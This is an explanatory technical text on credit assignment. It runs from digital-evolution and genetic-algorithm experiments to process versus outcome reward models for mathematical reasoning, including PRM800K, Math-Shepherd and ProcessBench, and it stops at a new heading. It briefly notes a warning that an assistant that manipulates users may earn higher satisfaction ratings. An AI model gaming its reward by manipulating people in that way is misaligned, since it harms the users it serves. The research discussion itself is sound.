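The approximate rate of crossing follows from a few quantities. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the probabilities of the first and second mutation at each birth, and $p$ the probability that an organism with both mutations founds a line that takes over the population instead of dying out early by accident. In each generation about $N\mu_1$ new families begin. Each has about $1/\delta$ members, and each member has a probability $\mu_2$ of being born with the second mutation too. So the number of successful crossings per generation is about

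$$N\mu_1 \times \frac{1}{\delta} \times \mu_2 \times p$$

In Avida, the probability that a given instruction changes into one particular other instruction is 0.0025/25, or 0.0001. With 3,600 organisms, 0.36 new families begin per generation. Suppose the first mutation halves fitness and the pair together quadruples it, as in the lineage that lost NAND. In a simple model of random births and deaths, a fourfold advantage makes $p$ about 0.75. The rate is then 0.36 × 2 × 0.0001 × 0.75, or one crossing in about 18,500 generations, which is slightly longer than a whole run. If the first mutation cost only 5%, a crossing would take about 1,850 generations. (The formula assumes that the harm is severe enough to end each family quickly, which in this example means a loss well above 1%. It also assumes that the pair of mutations would work in any member of the population.)

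If a rule removed every harmful mutant at birth, the population could cross only when both mutations happened in the same act of copying, which is how four of the 23 populations gained EQU. Each family would then offer one chance instead of $1/\delta$, so the rule would reduce crossings most when the mutation it rejects is only slightly harmful. Crossings would be half as frequent for a mutation that halves fitness and a twentieth as frequent for one that reduces it by 5%.

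The same numbers can be used to work out when fitness is a poor guide to such a mutation's value. An average organism has a 1 in 3,600 chance, about 0.00028, of being the ancestor of the whole later population. An organism that has lost half its fitness can become that ancestor only if its line acquires the second mutation. Its family can expect one further birth, so the probability is 0.0001 × 0.75 = 0.000075, or about a quarter of the average. Given the information available at the time, the mutation was therefore harmful to both fitness and reproductive value. With a loss of 5%, however, the family can expect 19 further births, and the probability rises to about 0.0014, or five times the average, even though the mutation still lowers fitness. The two measures disagree for any loss below about 21%. If several different second mutations could complete the function, the two measures would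 also disagree for larger losses.

### Populations without harmful mutations

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested whether harmful steps matter for evolution as a whole, beyond the three necessary ones found in 23 populations. They barred harmful mutations from some populations of digital organisms and compared them with unrestricted controls. In the long run, the controls reached significantly higher fitness, because some of the harmful mutations let them cross fitness valleys that the restricted populations could not.

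Covert's dissertation describes several ways of barring these mutations, with 50 populations for each. The simplest is to undo each harmful mutation before the newborn enters the population. But this also reduces the total number of mutations, which might itself slow evolution. Another version therefore replaced each harmful mutation with a new random one, redrawing until the mutation was of a permitted kind. Covert also tried both methods with a tolerance, so that a mutation could stay if it reduced fitness by less than 1%. The unrestricted populations ended with significantly higher fitness in every comparison.

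Covert also tracked individual mutations that had reduced fitness by more than 1% when they occurred. Some were still in the most common genome at the end of a run, and later mutations had made all of these beneficial. He concludes that populations rarely cross fitness valleys, but that a crossing transforms the population when it happens. In a blog post about the work, he adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will matter.

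In one lineage that he replayed, the misleading step was beneficial. An early mutation slightly increased fitness by shortening the time the organism needed to copy itself. More than 10,000 different genomes came to carry this mutation, but it made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve. The harmful mutation that later led to EQU overwrote this improvement, so the population had to lose the earlier gain before it could evolve EQU.

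According to the summary published with the 2013 data, the benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when Covert and colleagues substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. A low rate may have this effect because, under the formula for crossing a valley, halving the probability of each mutation makes crossings four times rarer. The benefit remained when the organisms could exchange genetic material. When Covert and colleagues barred neutral mutations instead of harmful ones, pairs of harmful and compensating mutations partly made up for the loss.

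A different kind of simulation gave similar evidence. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, evolved populations of 1,000 simulated RNA molecules, with higher fitness for molecules that folded into something closer to a target shape. Some mutations that were harmful at first still spread to at least 95% of the population. More than half of these became beneficial while spreading, because another mutation changed their effect. Such successes were very rare, at around one in 100,000 mutations, but the same was true of mutations that were beneficial from the start. The remaining harmful mutations spread by chance or by hitchhiking, meaning they were in the same molecule as a beneficial mutation and spread along with it.

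### The Royal Road experiments

Hitchhiking can make intermediate rewards counterproductive. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, discovered this in an experiment they expected to show the opposite. A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of bit strings, scores each one and makes more copies of those with higher scores. It also occasionally flips a bit, and it swaps segments between pairs of strings, which is called crossover. In theory, crossover makes the method efficient because it can combine good segments that arose separately in different strings.

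Mitchell and colleagues designed a problem to suit this method. The goal was a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block scored 8 points if it was all ones and nothing otherwise. Each complete quarter of the string, made up of two neighbouring blocks, scored 16 extra points, each complete half 32 more, and the full string another 64. These bonuses were meant to lay out a "royal road" to the solution. For comparison, they removed the bonuses for quarters and halves. In later papers, they called a function that rewards only the eight blocks R1, and one that also rewards combinations of them R2.

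Over 50 runs each, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the solution with the intermediate bonuses and 427 without them. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute the slowdown to hitchhiking, in which useless bits spread because they share a string with a rewarded block. Suppose one string completes the first two blocks. With the bonuses it scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string with a single complete block elsewhere scores 8. Copies of the leading string quickly fill the population, carrying its other 48 bits with them, including many useless zeros. The complete blocks that other strings had found in those positions become rare or disappear, and the search has to find them again. Without the bonus, the leading string scores only 16, so it spreads more slowly and crossover has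 more time to combine it with the others. A useless step earns credit from an outcome reward in much the same way, because it is part of the same attempt as a useful one.

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report a second surprise in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, which compares the genetic algorithm on R1 with hill climbing. Hill climbing works on a single string and changes one bit at a time.

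| Method | Average number of strings scored before finding the solution |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill climbing that accepts equal scores | 6,179 |
| Hill climbing that accepts only higher scores (two versions) | not found within 256,000 |

Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the hill climbers' different results to how they handle neutral changes. Most single flips on R1 leave the score unchanged, because a block scores nothing until all its bits are ones. A hill climber that accepts only improvements restarts from a new random string as soon as no single flip completes a block. The successful method flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Its incomplete blocks can therefore keep changing until one of them is all ones.

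Mitchell and colleagues calculate how long this should take. A single block takes about 301 trials. Later blocks take longer because more flips land in blocks that are already complete. When half the blocks are complete, only half the flips are useful. The expected total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/8), or about 6,550, which is close to the measured average.

The successful hill climber rejects every harmful step. This is the right policy on R1, because a complete block is always part of the solution and the search never has to break one. In Avida, however, the route to EQU often involved losing a function that the organism had already been rewarded for, so a rule against harmful steps would have closed off those routes.

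Mitchell and colleagues also worked out that a genetic algorithm would need only about 700 trials on R1 if it kept every block it found and combined them at once. No real algorithm can do this, because it would have to know in advance which blocks mattered, but the calculation shows that searching with a population is not inherently slow. They then designed a 128-bit problem, R4, which still rewarded combinations of blocks but raised the score by only 0.2 at each new level, from a starting score of 1. The genetic algorithm now reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber, although neither reached the fourth within a million trials. They describe these results as preliminary. They had also changed the population size and the crossover method, so the smaller rewards may not fully explain the genetic algorithm's better performance.

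The Royal Road results are consistent with the Avida results because both versions of the 1992 problem rewarded the eight basic blocks. If only the complete string had scored, the search would have had to find one string among $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, with nothing to guide it. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU were in the same position. Both systems needed some intermediate rewards. The harm came from rewards large enough to displace everything else the population had found or, in Covert's experiments, from a rule that blocked all harmful steps.

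### Differences between a population and a trained policy

A mutation in Avida changes the program itself, so it is more like a training update than an action during an attempt, which leaves the policy unchanged. The Avida results are therefore more relevant to which rewards will let a learner acquire a difficult skill than to how to score one action within an attempt.

A population also keeps many lineages at once. When a mutation is harmful, a weak organism takes up one of 3,600 places for a generation or two, and the others carry on as before. The population can therefore tolerate vast numbers of harmful mutations for the sake of a few useful ones. A developer who trains one policy has a single set of weights, so an update that halves its performance affects every later attempt. GRPO's groups of attempts don't solve this problem, because the update combines their results into one policy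 instead of keeping each attempt as a separate lineage that could develop further.

Mutations are also random, while an agent chooses its actions. After the loss of NAND, a given birth had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one particular second mutation. The programmer agent, by contrast, almost always follows its diagnostic test with an edit based on the result. If the organism that lost NAND could have chosen its next mutation similarly, its reproductive value would have been about a thousand times the average instead of a quarter of it. A step that looks harmful is therefore much more promising when a competent agent takes it deliberately than when it happens by accident. How much more depends on how reliably the agent follows it up.

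## Mathematics solutions marked step by step by people

A mathematics teacher can read one line of a solution and judge whether it is right. Two papers used such judgements in the founding comparisons of process and outcome supervision for language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a harder set called MATH, and the 500 problems held out for testing became a standard benchmark, MATH-500. Leading models now solve nearly all the problems in both sets, so the error rates from 2022 and 2023 are of historical interest, but the comparisons between the two kinds of feedback are still useful.

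### Two error rates on school problems

Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. A program can filter out wrong answers, but it can't easily detect bad reasoning behind a right one. One problem asks how many face masks a character uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

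The most process-based model learned by imitating complete human solutions. The most outcome-based model began with five worked examples in its prompt, then generated its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. Imitation required hundreds of tokens of human-written text per problem, while the outcome-based method required one to four tokens. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the final answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model.

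| What the model trained on | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions with the highest ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

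The two kinds of training differ by only one or two percentage points on final answers, but the outcome-based model does much worse on reasoning. When an ORM helps to choose the solution, its trace error is 12.4%, against 4.4% for the other model. These figures are noisy because raters checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed about subtle errors. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters object, the figures fall to 2.1% and 0.6%, or about four solutions against one. If one objection is enough, they rise to 22.8% and 8.3%. The outcome-based model is worse by either standard, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

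The last row of the table is surprising because that model never trained on human judgements of single steps. Its ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right. Yet the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a sound step than to check an answer by working it out internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps can be useful in other tasks. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

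### Steps that need undoing

To train their PRM, Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained something false, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The second condition depends on which steps can follow, so even a true statement can count as a mistake if it commits the solution to a wrong course. True but pointless statements are allowed because the solver doesn't have to undo them. Raters did not always apply the rule this leniently. One marked a solution as faulty because it had a blank line before the final answer, and the researchers disagreed.

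They also tried a strictly myopic training procedure. At each step the model proposed 96 possible next steps, the PRM picked the best, and the model continued from it. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Starting from the model that imitated human solutions, this gave a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%. Picking whole solutions with an ORM gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so looking only one step ahead did no visible harm. School problems have short solutions, and a correct next step is nearly always a good one.

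Step-by-step selection at test time was slightly worse than choosing among finished solutions. Final-answer error was about one percentage point higher with the PRM and three points higher with the ORM. When the first author read the affected problems, the main cause seemed to be a lack of variety. At some point all 96 candidates were wrong, often with the same mistake, so even a perfect reward model could not have picked a correct one. Finished solutions differed more because small variations in early steps led to different continuations.

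### Three labels in PRM800K

Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on 1,560 marked solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, with roughly 800,000 step labels, and released them as PRM800K. A version of GPT-4 wrote these solutions. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method.

The instructions defined three labels. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only computations that were easy to verify. It was positive if it met these conditions and "also progresses towards the solution". Every other step was negative, so a true statement could be negative if it was too hard to check. The instructions suggested a limit of about 30 seconds. Lightman and colleagues used the neutral label to put off deciding how to treat valid steps that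 made no progress until they ranked solutions.

A step's progress is harder to judge than its correctness. One MATH problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and the model solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, because it is hard to tell which trigonometric identities will help. A labeller can confirm an identity in seconds but may not know whether it will help. Correctness labels can still approve the early steps of the rare successful solution. If steps were scored by the model's own likelihood of success instead, the scores would start at about 0.001, and most of those early steps would score very low until the model had found an approach that works.

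In the first phase of labelling, labellers saw several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a positive one or, if there was none, from a neutral one. A valid step could therefore be kept even if it did little to advance the solution, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps "that said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". This phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

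Stopping at the first mistake kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, but process supervision also gives its location. PRM800K therefore contains no judgements of the steps after a mistake, including any attempt to correct it. Uesato and colleagues had labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the solution recovered.

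Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase were correct, although 74% of the labelled steps were. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that labels on solutions chosen this way were each about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

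### Choosing the best of many solutions

Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by best-of-N selection. The generator wrote N solutions to a problem, the reward model picked one, and a program checked the final answer. They didn't use the scores to train the generator. With N = 1,860, the PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew as N increased.

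They also tested all three methods with N = 100 on examination questions too recent to be in the model's training data.

| Examination | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
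| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM scored lower than a simple vote on all three AP examinations and higher overall only because of the competition problems. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as N grew. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions, and some of them happen to score well. The PRM was much less vulnerable to this.

A PRM produces one score per step, so ranking solutions requires combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. They also tried using the lowest step score as the solution's score. In both cases they had to decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

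Suppose a PRM gives each step of a five-step solution a 0.98 probability of being positive and a 0.02 probability of being negative. A second solution has the same five steps plus three harmless digressions, each with probabilities of 0.20 for positive, 0.77 for neutral and 0.03 for negative. A third solution has no digressions, but one of its five steps has a 0.40 probability of being negative.

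| Scoring rule | Direct solution | With three digressions | With one doubtful step | Result on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, neutral counts as positive | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 78.2% |
| Minimum, neutral counts as positive | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 77.6% |
| Product, neutral counts as negative | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.55 | 77.4% |
| Minimum, neutral counts as negative | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 77.8% |

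When neutral steps count as positive, the product falls a little with every extra step, because the PRM always gives a step a probability below 1, so the product slightly favours short solutions. A digression changes the minimum only if it is the lowest-scoring step. Counting neutral steps as negative has a much larger effect in this example, because both rules then rank the sound but roundabout solution below one that may well contain an error.

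The choice of rule hardly mattered on the actual test problems, where the best and worst rules were only four problems apart. This is probably because the ranking has to find only one sound solution without digressions, and a pool of 1,860 often contains one. A large pool does not make up for a poor rule when the scores are used as training rewards, so the choice between adding step scores and taking their minimum has larger effects there.

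The PRM ranked some solutions with useless steps first. One problem asks for an odd number *t* below 23 such that *t*(*t* + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The generator, which solved it in 5.8% of attempts, worked out that (*t* + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2. It tried *t* + 1 = 3, which fails, and then *t* + 1 = 5, which gives *t* = 4, which is even. It then used the other square root to get *t* = 17. Trying 3 contributed nothing to the answer, but the statement that it fails was correct, and the PRM ranked this solution first out of 1,860. Lightman and colleagues picked the example for display, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

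### Right answers for wrong reasons

The large ORM and PRM were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's consisted mainly of convincing but wrong solutions. The ORM's labels were also less accurate, because a program produced them by checking only final answers. It would have marked the face-mask solution as correct. An ORM trained on such labels may do badly because some are wrong, rather than because they lack detail.

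To separate these explanations, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. The first group received process labels up to the first mistake. The second received one label per solution, marked "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step. The third received the result of the final-answer check. If the large PRM detects the mistake in the face-mask solution, the first group's labels show where the mistake is, the second group's label shows only that the solution contains one, and the third group's label marks the solution as correct.

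Process labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM were clearly better than final-answer checks, so part of the usual ORM's disadvantage came from faulty labels. The rest came from labels that didn't locate the mistake. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, because MATH arguably has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader.

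However, the large PRM could supply those better outcome labels only because people had already marked hundreds of thousands of steps. A developer who has only an answer key gets the weaker labels. The large PRM also misses some mistakes, and the smaller models may learn to miss them too. In one example, the large PRM accepted a claim that two people could exchange balls of the same colour in 5 ways, when there were 10.

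The two teams' results seem to conflict, since only Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision had a clear advantage on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which matches the 2022 result. With equal numbers of solutions, process supervision performed better, but it also cost far more, because people had to label the steps while final answers could be checked automatically.

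### When total rewards are enough

Lightman and colleagues believe that process supervision worked because it makes credit assignment easier. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that one more solution is wrong conveys little. Jia and colleagues doubt that this disadvantage is inherent in outcome data, and their case rests on a guarantee for the least-squares method that fits step rewards to recorded totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the same quantity under the fitted step rewards $\hat r$. Their theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

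$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $H$ is the number of steps in each, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions the method considers. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ compares $\pi$ with the policy that produced the records. It is the largest value, over all combinations of state and action, of the probability that $\pi$ reaches the combination divided by the probability that the recording policy does.

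The theorem assumes that one fixed policy produced all the attempts independently. It also assumes that each recorded total lies between 0 and 1 and is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, and that the true reward function is among those considered. The state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next (the Markov property).

The strength of the coverage assumption depends on what counts as a state. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options. The recording policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state is only the number of choices made so far, each combination of state and action is at most twice as likely under the new policy, so $C = 2$. If the state is the full list of earlier choices, as it is for a language model that conditions on its whole text, the new policy's last state and action had a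 1 in $2^{20}$ chance under the recording policy, so $C$ is about a million.

The proof works because different attempts pass through the same states. Suppose there are two ways to reach a certain state, A and B, and two ways to continue from it, C and D. The recorded totals are 0.3 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, and 0.6 for B then C. Nobody has recorded B then D, but its total must be 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. We can't tell from the records how much of the 0.3 belongs to A and how much to C, but every way of dividing it gives the same prediction. If the state also included the route taken to reach it, the reward for D could differ after A and after B, and the fourth total could not be predicted from the other three.

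The Markov property limits the risk that large errors in the fitted rewards cancel on the recorded attempts but not under a new policy. Given the current state, what comes next is independent of what came before. Consider a state that the recording policy visits often. If the accumulated error before that state varied a lot between attempts, the later steps could not consistently cancel it, and the totals would be visibly wrong. The error before the state must therefore be close to some constant, and the error after it close to minus that constant. States where this fails are rare in the records, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often as the recording policy does.

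The error at each step is therefore close to the difference between the constants of two successive states. This error has the same form as the potential-based reward for the bicycle, so it cancels along any route through well-covered states. The fitted rewards can therefore rank policies correctly even if they credit the wrong steps, but a student or safety inspector could not necessarily use them to find which step was mistaken.

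"Process supervision" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in PRM800K. In the theorem, process data consist of the true reward for each step, and these rewards add up to the outcome. If only a right final answer earns a reward, every true step reward before the last is zero, and process data and outcome data are identical. A human label that locates the first mistake is information that neither contains. The theorem therefore neither conflicts with nor explains the advantage that Lightman and colleagues found.

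### Advantages and action values as step rewards

The other result from Jia and colleagues, which is closer to how developers use step scores, is that a learner can safely add up advantages from any reference policy. Adding up action values instead can fail, even in a problem with only two steps. If the estimated advantages contain errors, the possible loss grows with the size of the errors and the number of steps.

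The first step is to go left or right, and neither choice gives an immediate reward. On the left, the better of two final actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. On the right, the better action gives 2/3 and the other gives 1/2. The reference policy goes left and always picks the worse final action. A learner that picks the better final action on either side would get the following scores.

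| Route | True reward | Action values | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The learner that adds up action values goes right and loses 1/3, because it counts the reference policy's expected reward of 1/2 at the first step and then the full 2/3 at the second. Advantages avoid this double counting by subtracting what the first score already included. But the first step's advantage alone is still higher for going right, 1/2 compared with 0, because the reference policy does so poorly on the left that going there looks worthless. A myopic learner would therefore make the wrong choice even with accurate advantages.

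### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem on total rewards covers learning from existing records, and Jia and colleagues leave learning from new attempts to future work. A learner that must find its own successes can end up like the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, whose records would contain no success to learn from. The theorem's coverage coefficient for a policy that succeeds would then be infinite.

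The theorem also covers only the number of attempts, not computing time. It assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, which can be difficult in practice when the candidates are large neural networks. A polynomial factor can still be large. Jia and colleagues compare a variant of their method with a similar one that receives the reward for every step. Without the assumption that total rewards stay between 0 and 1, their guarantee requires $H^3$ times as many attempts as the other method's for the same accuracy, or a thousand times as many for ten-step solutions. They suspect that the extra factor comes from their central lemma, and they have not shown that it is unavoidable.

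Finally, the theorem assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. An answer key satisfies this assumption if the aim is correct final answers, but not if the aim is sound reasoning. For example, the face-mask solution has a recorded total of 1, but judged by its reasoning it should have 0. More records from the same answer key would make the fitted rewards match the key more closely, including its mistakes.

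## Step scores estimated by finishing the solution many times

People read about 800,000 steps to label PRM800K. A developer with only an answer key can label a step without human labelers by cutting the solution off after that step, having a model finish it several times, and counting how many of the completions reach the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) developed this method for mathematics in *Math-Shepherd*, and it became a common source of training data for PRMs.

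A step labeled this way gets a high score if the solutions that contain it tend to succeed, even if the step itself seems dull or wasteful. The objection that step scores ignore the future therefore doesn't apply to these labels. But the label measures how often a particular model succeeds from that point, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

### How rollouts label a step

Wang and colleagues took solutions that two small models had written to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. For each step, they gave the problem and the solution through that step to another model, the completer. The completer wrote $N = 8$ rollouts, and a program compared their final answers with the answer key. If $K$ of the $N$ answers are right, the soft label is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. A ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. They labelled about 440,000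 solutions and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

The soft label estimates the action value $Q$ under the completer's policy. If a step contains a mistake and the completer repairs it in 6 of 8 rollouts, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If a step is sound but the problem is so difficult that the completer succeeds one time in ten, the step gets a hard label of 0 with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, the chance that all 8 rollouts fail.

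| Step | Completer's true success rate | Chance of hard label 1 with 8 rollouts | With 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, usually repaired | 0.75 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sound, in a very hard problem | 0.10 | 57% | 97% |
| Wrong, seldom repaired | 0.10 | 57% | 97% |

More rollouts make the sound step more likely to pass, but also the mistake that the completer rarely repairs. No number of rollouts can distinguish the last two steps, because the completer succeeds equally often after both.

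Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at four rollouts and less often with more rollouts, which they attributed to wrong steps being labeled right. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as rollouts increased, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The automatic labels were markedly worse when the completer had not trained on the questions in the sample.

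The method worked for choosing answers. Among 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem by a version of LLaMA2-70B, the PRM picked a right answer for 44.5% of problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and that GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, which differed in style from the ones the PRM had to rank.

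### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

A PRM can pick right answers without being able to find mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a model can find them, using 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition problems. The model must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the solutions and could see the reference answers as they did so. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, out of at most five. They discarded about 30% of the solutions this way, presumably including many of the most debatable cases.

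The measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds exactly the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 100% on the sound ones and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, used this test to compare sources of labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on rollout labels, on a larger language model's judgments of each step, and on PRM800K. They also had each PRM choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks.

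| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

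Training on human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, and the detection carried over to olympiad problems even though PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, contains only MATH problems. Rollout labels did best on school problems, where correct steps and promising steps are nearly always the same. The cleanest comparison is between the model judge's labels and the team's own rollout labels, because they cover the same solutions.

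On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts reported a mistake in 59% of the solutions that experts had found sound, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on human labels. Rollouts may have marked many sound steps in hard problems as failures, though the PRM may also have been less accurate on unfamiliar problems. By contrast, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 94% of the sound solutions but located only 7% of the errors.

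ProcessBench somewhat favours human labels, because PRM800K's labellers had done much the same task. After a sound step, a forecast of a 0.1 chance of reaching the right answer may be accurate and still count as a failure on ProcessBench. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure correctness, and the rollouts did poorly at that.

The team's rollout labels gave slightly higher best-of-8 accuracy than the human labels, but none of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A PRM can gain on this test by overlooking mistakes, because a strict PRM gives low scores to flawed solutions with right final answers and may lose a right answer by doing so. Among ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. In the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd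 data located the mistake 1.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels did so 28.2% of the time. Flawed reasoning also affects the rollout labels, since a rollout that reaches the right answer counts as a success even if its reasoning is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. When they applied the same filter to a larger collection, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. On unfiltered data, requiring more than one successful rollout for a positive label made results worse, probably because it gave negative labels to more steps that were sound but difficult.

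The final released PRMs used this filter and reached average F1 scores of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, scored 87.9. The smaller PRM also beat majority voting on best-of-8, with 67.6%. The filter probably helps because rollouts and judges make different mistakes. It also tends to remove steps whose correctness doesn't match their likelihood of success, such as errors that the completer usually repairs, so the PRM learns mostly from clear cases.

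More recent evidence also favours labels that locate mistakes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels got a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's method beat the other models trained in the same set-up, but the Qwen PRM, which had additional large-scale process supervision, was the strongest overall.

### Choosing a solution from its forecasts

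Rollout scores need a rule other than multiplication for combining steps. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, given the steps before it. But a rollout score is a forecast of success that already reflects all the steps so far, so multiplying rollout scores counts the same difficulty repeatedly.

Suppose one solution to a hard problem has forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 after its three steps, and another has 0.6 after each step. Multiplying the scores gives 0.045 and 0.216, and taking the lowest gives 0.1 and 0.6, so both rules choose the second solution. But the first solution is now more likely to be right, despite its poor early position, because its last forecast is 0.9 and the second solution's is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while products and minimums worked better for those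 trained on human or model-judge labels. But using only the last score makes a PRM very much like an ORM and defeats the purpose of scoring each step.

### Progress under a prover policy

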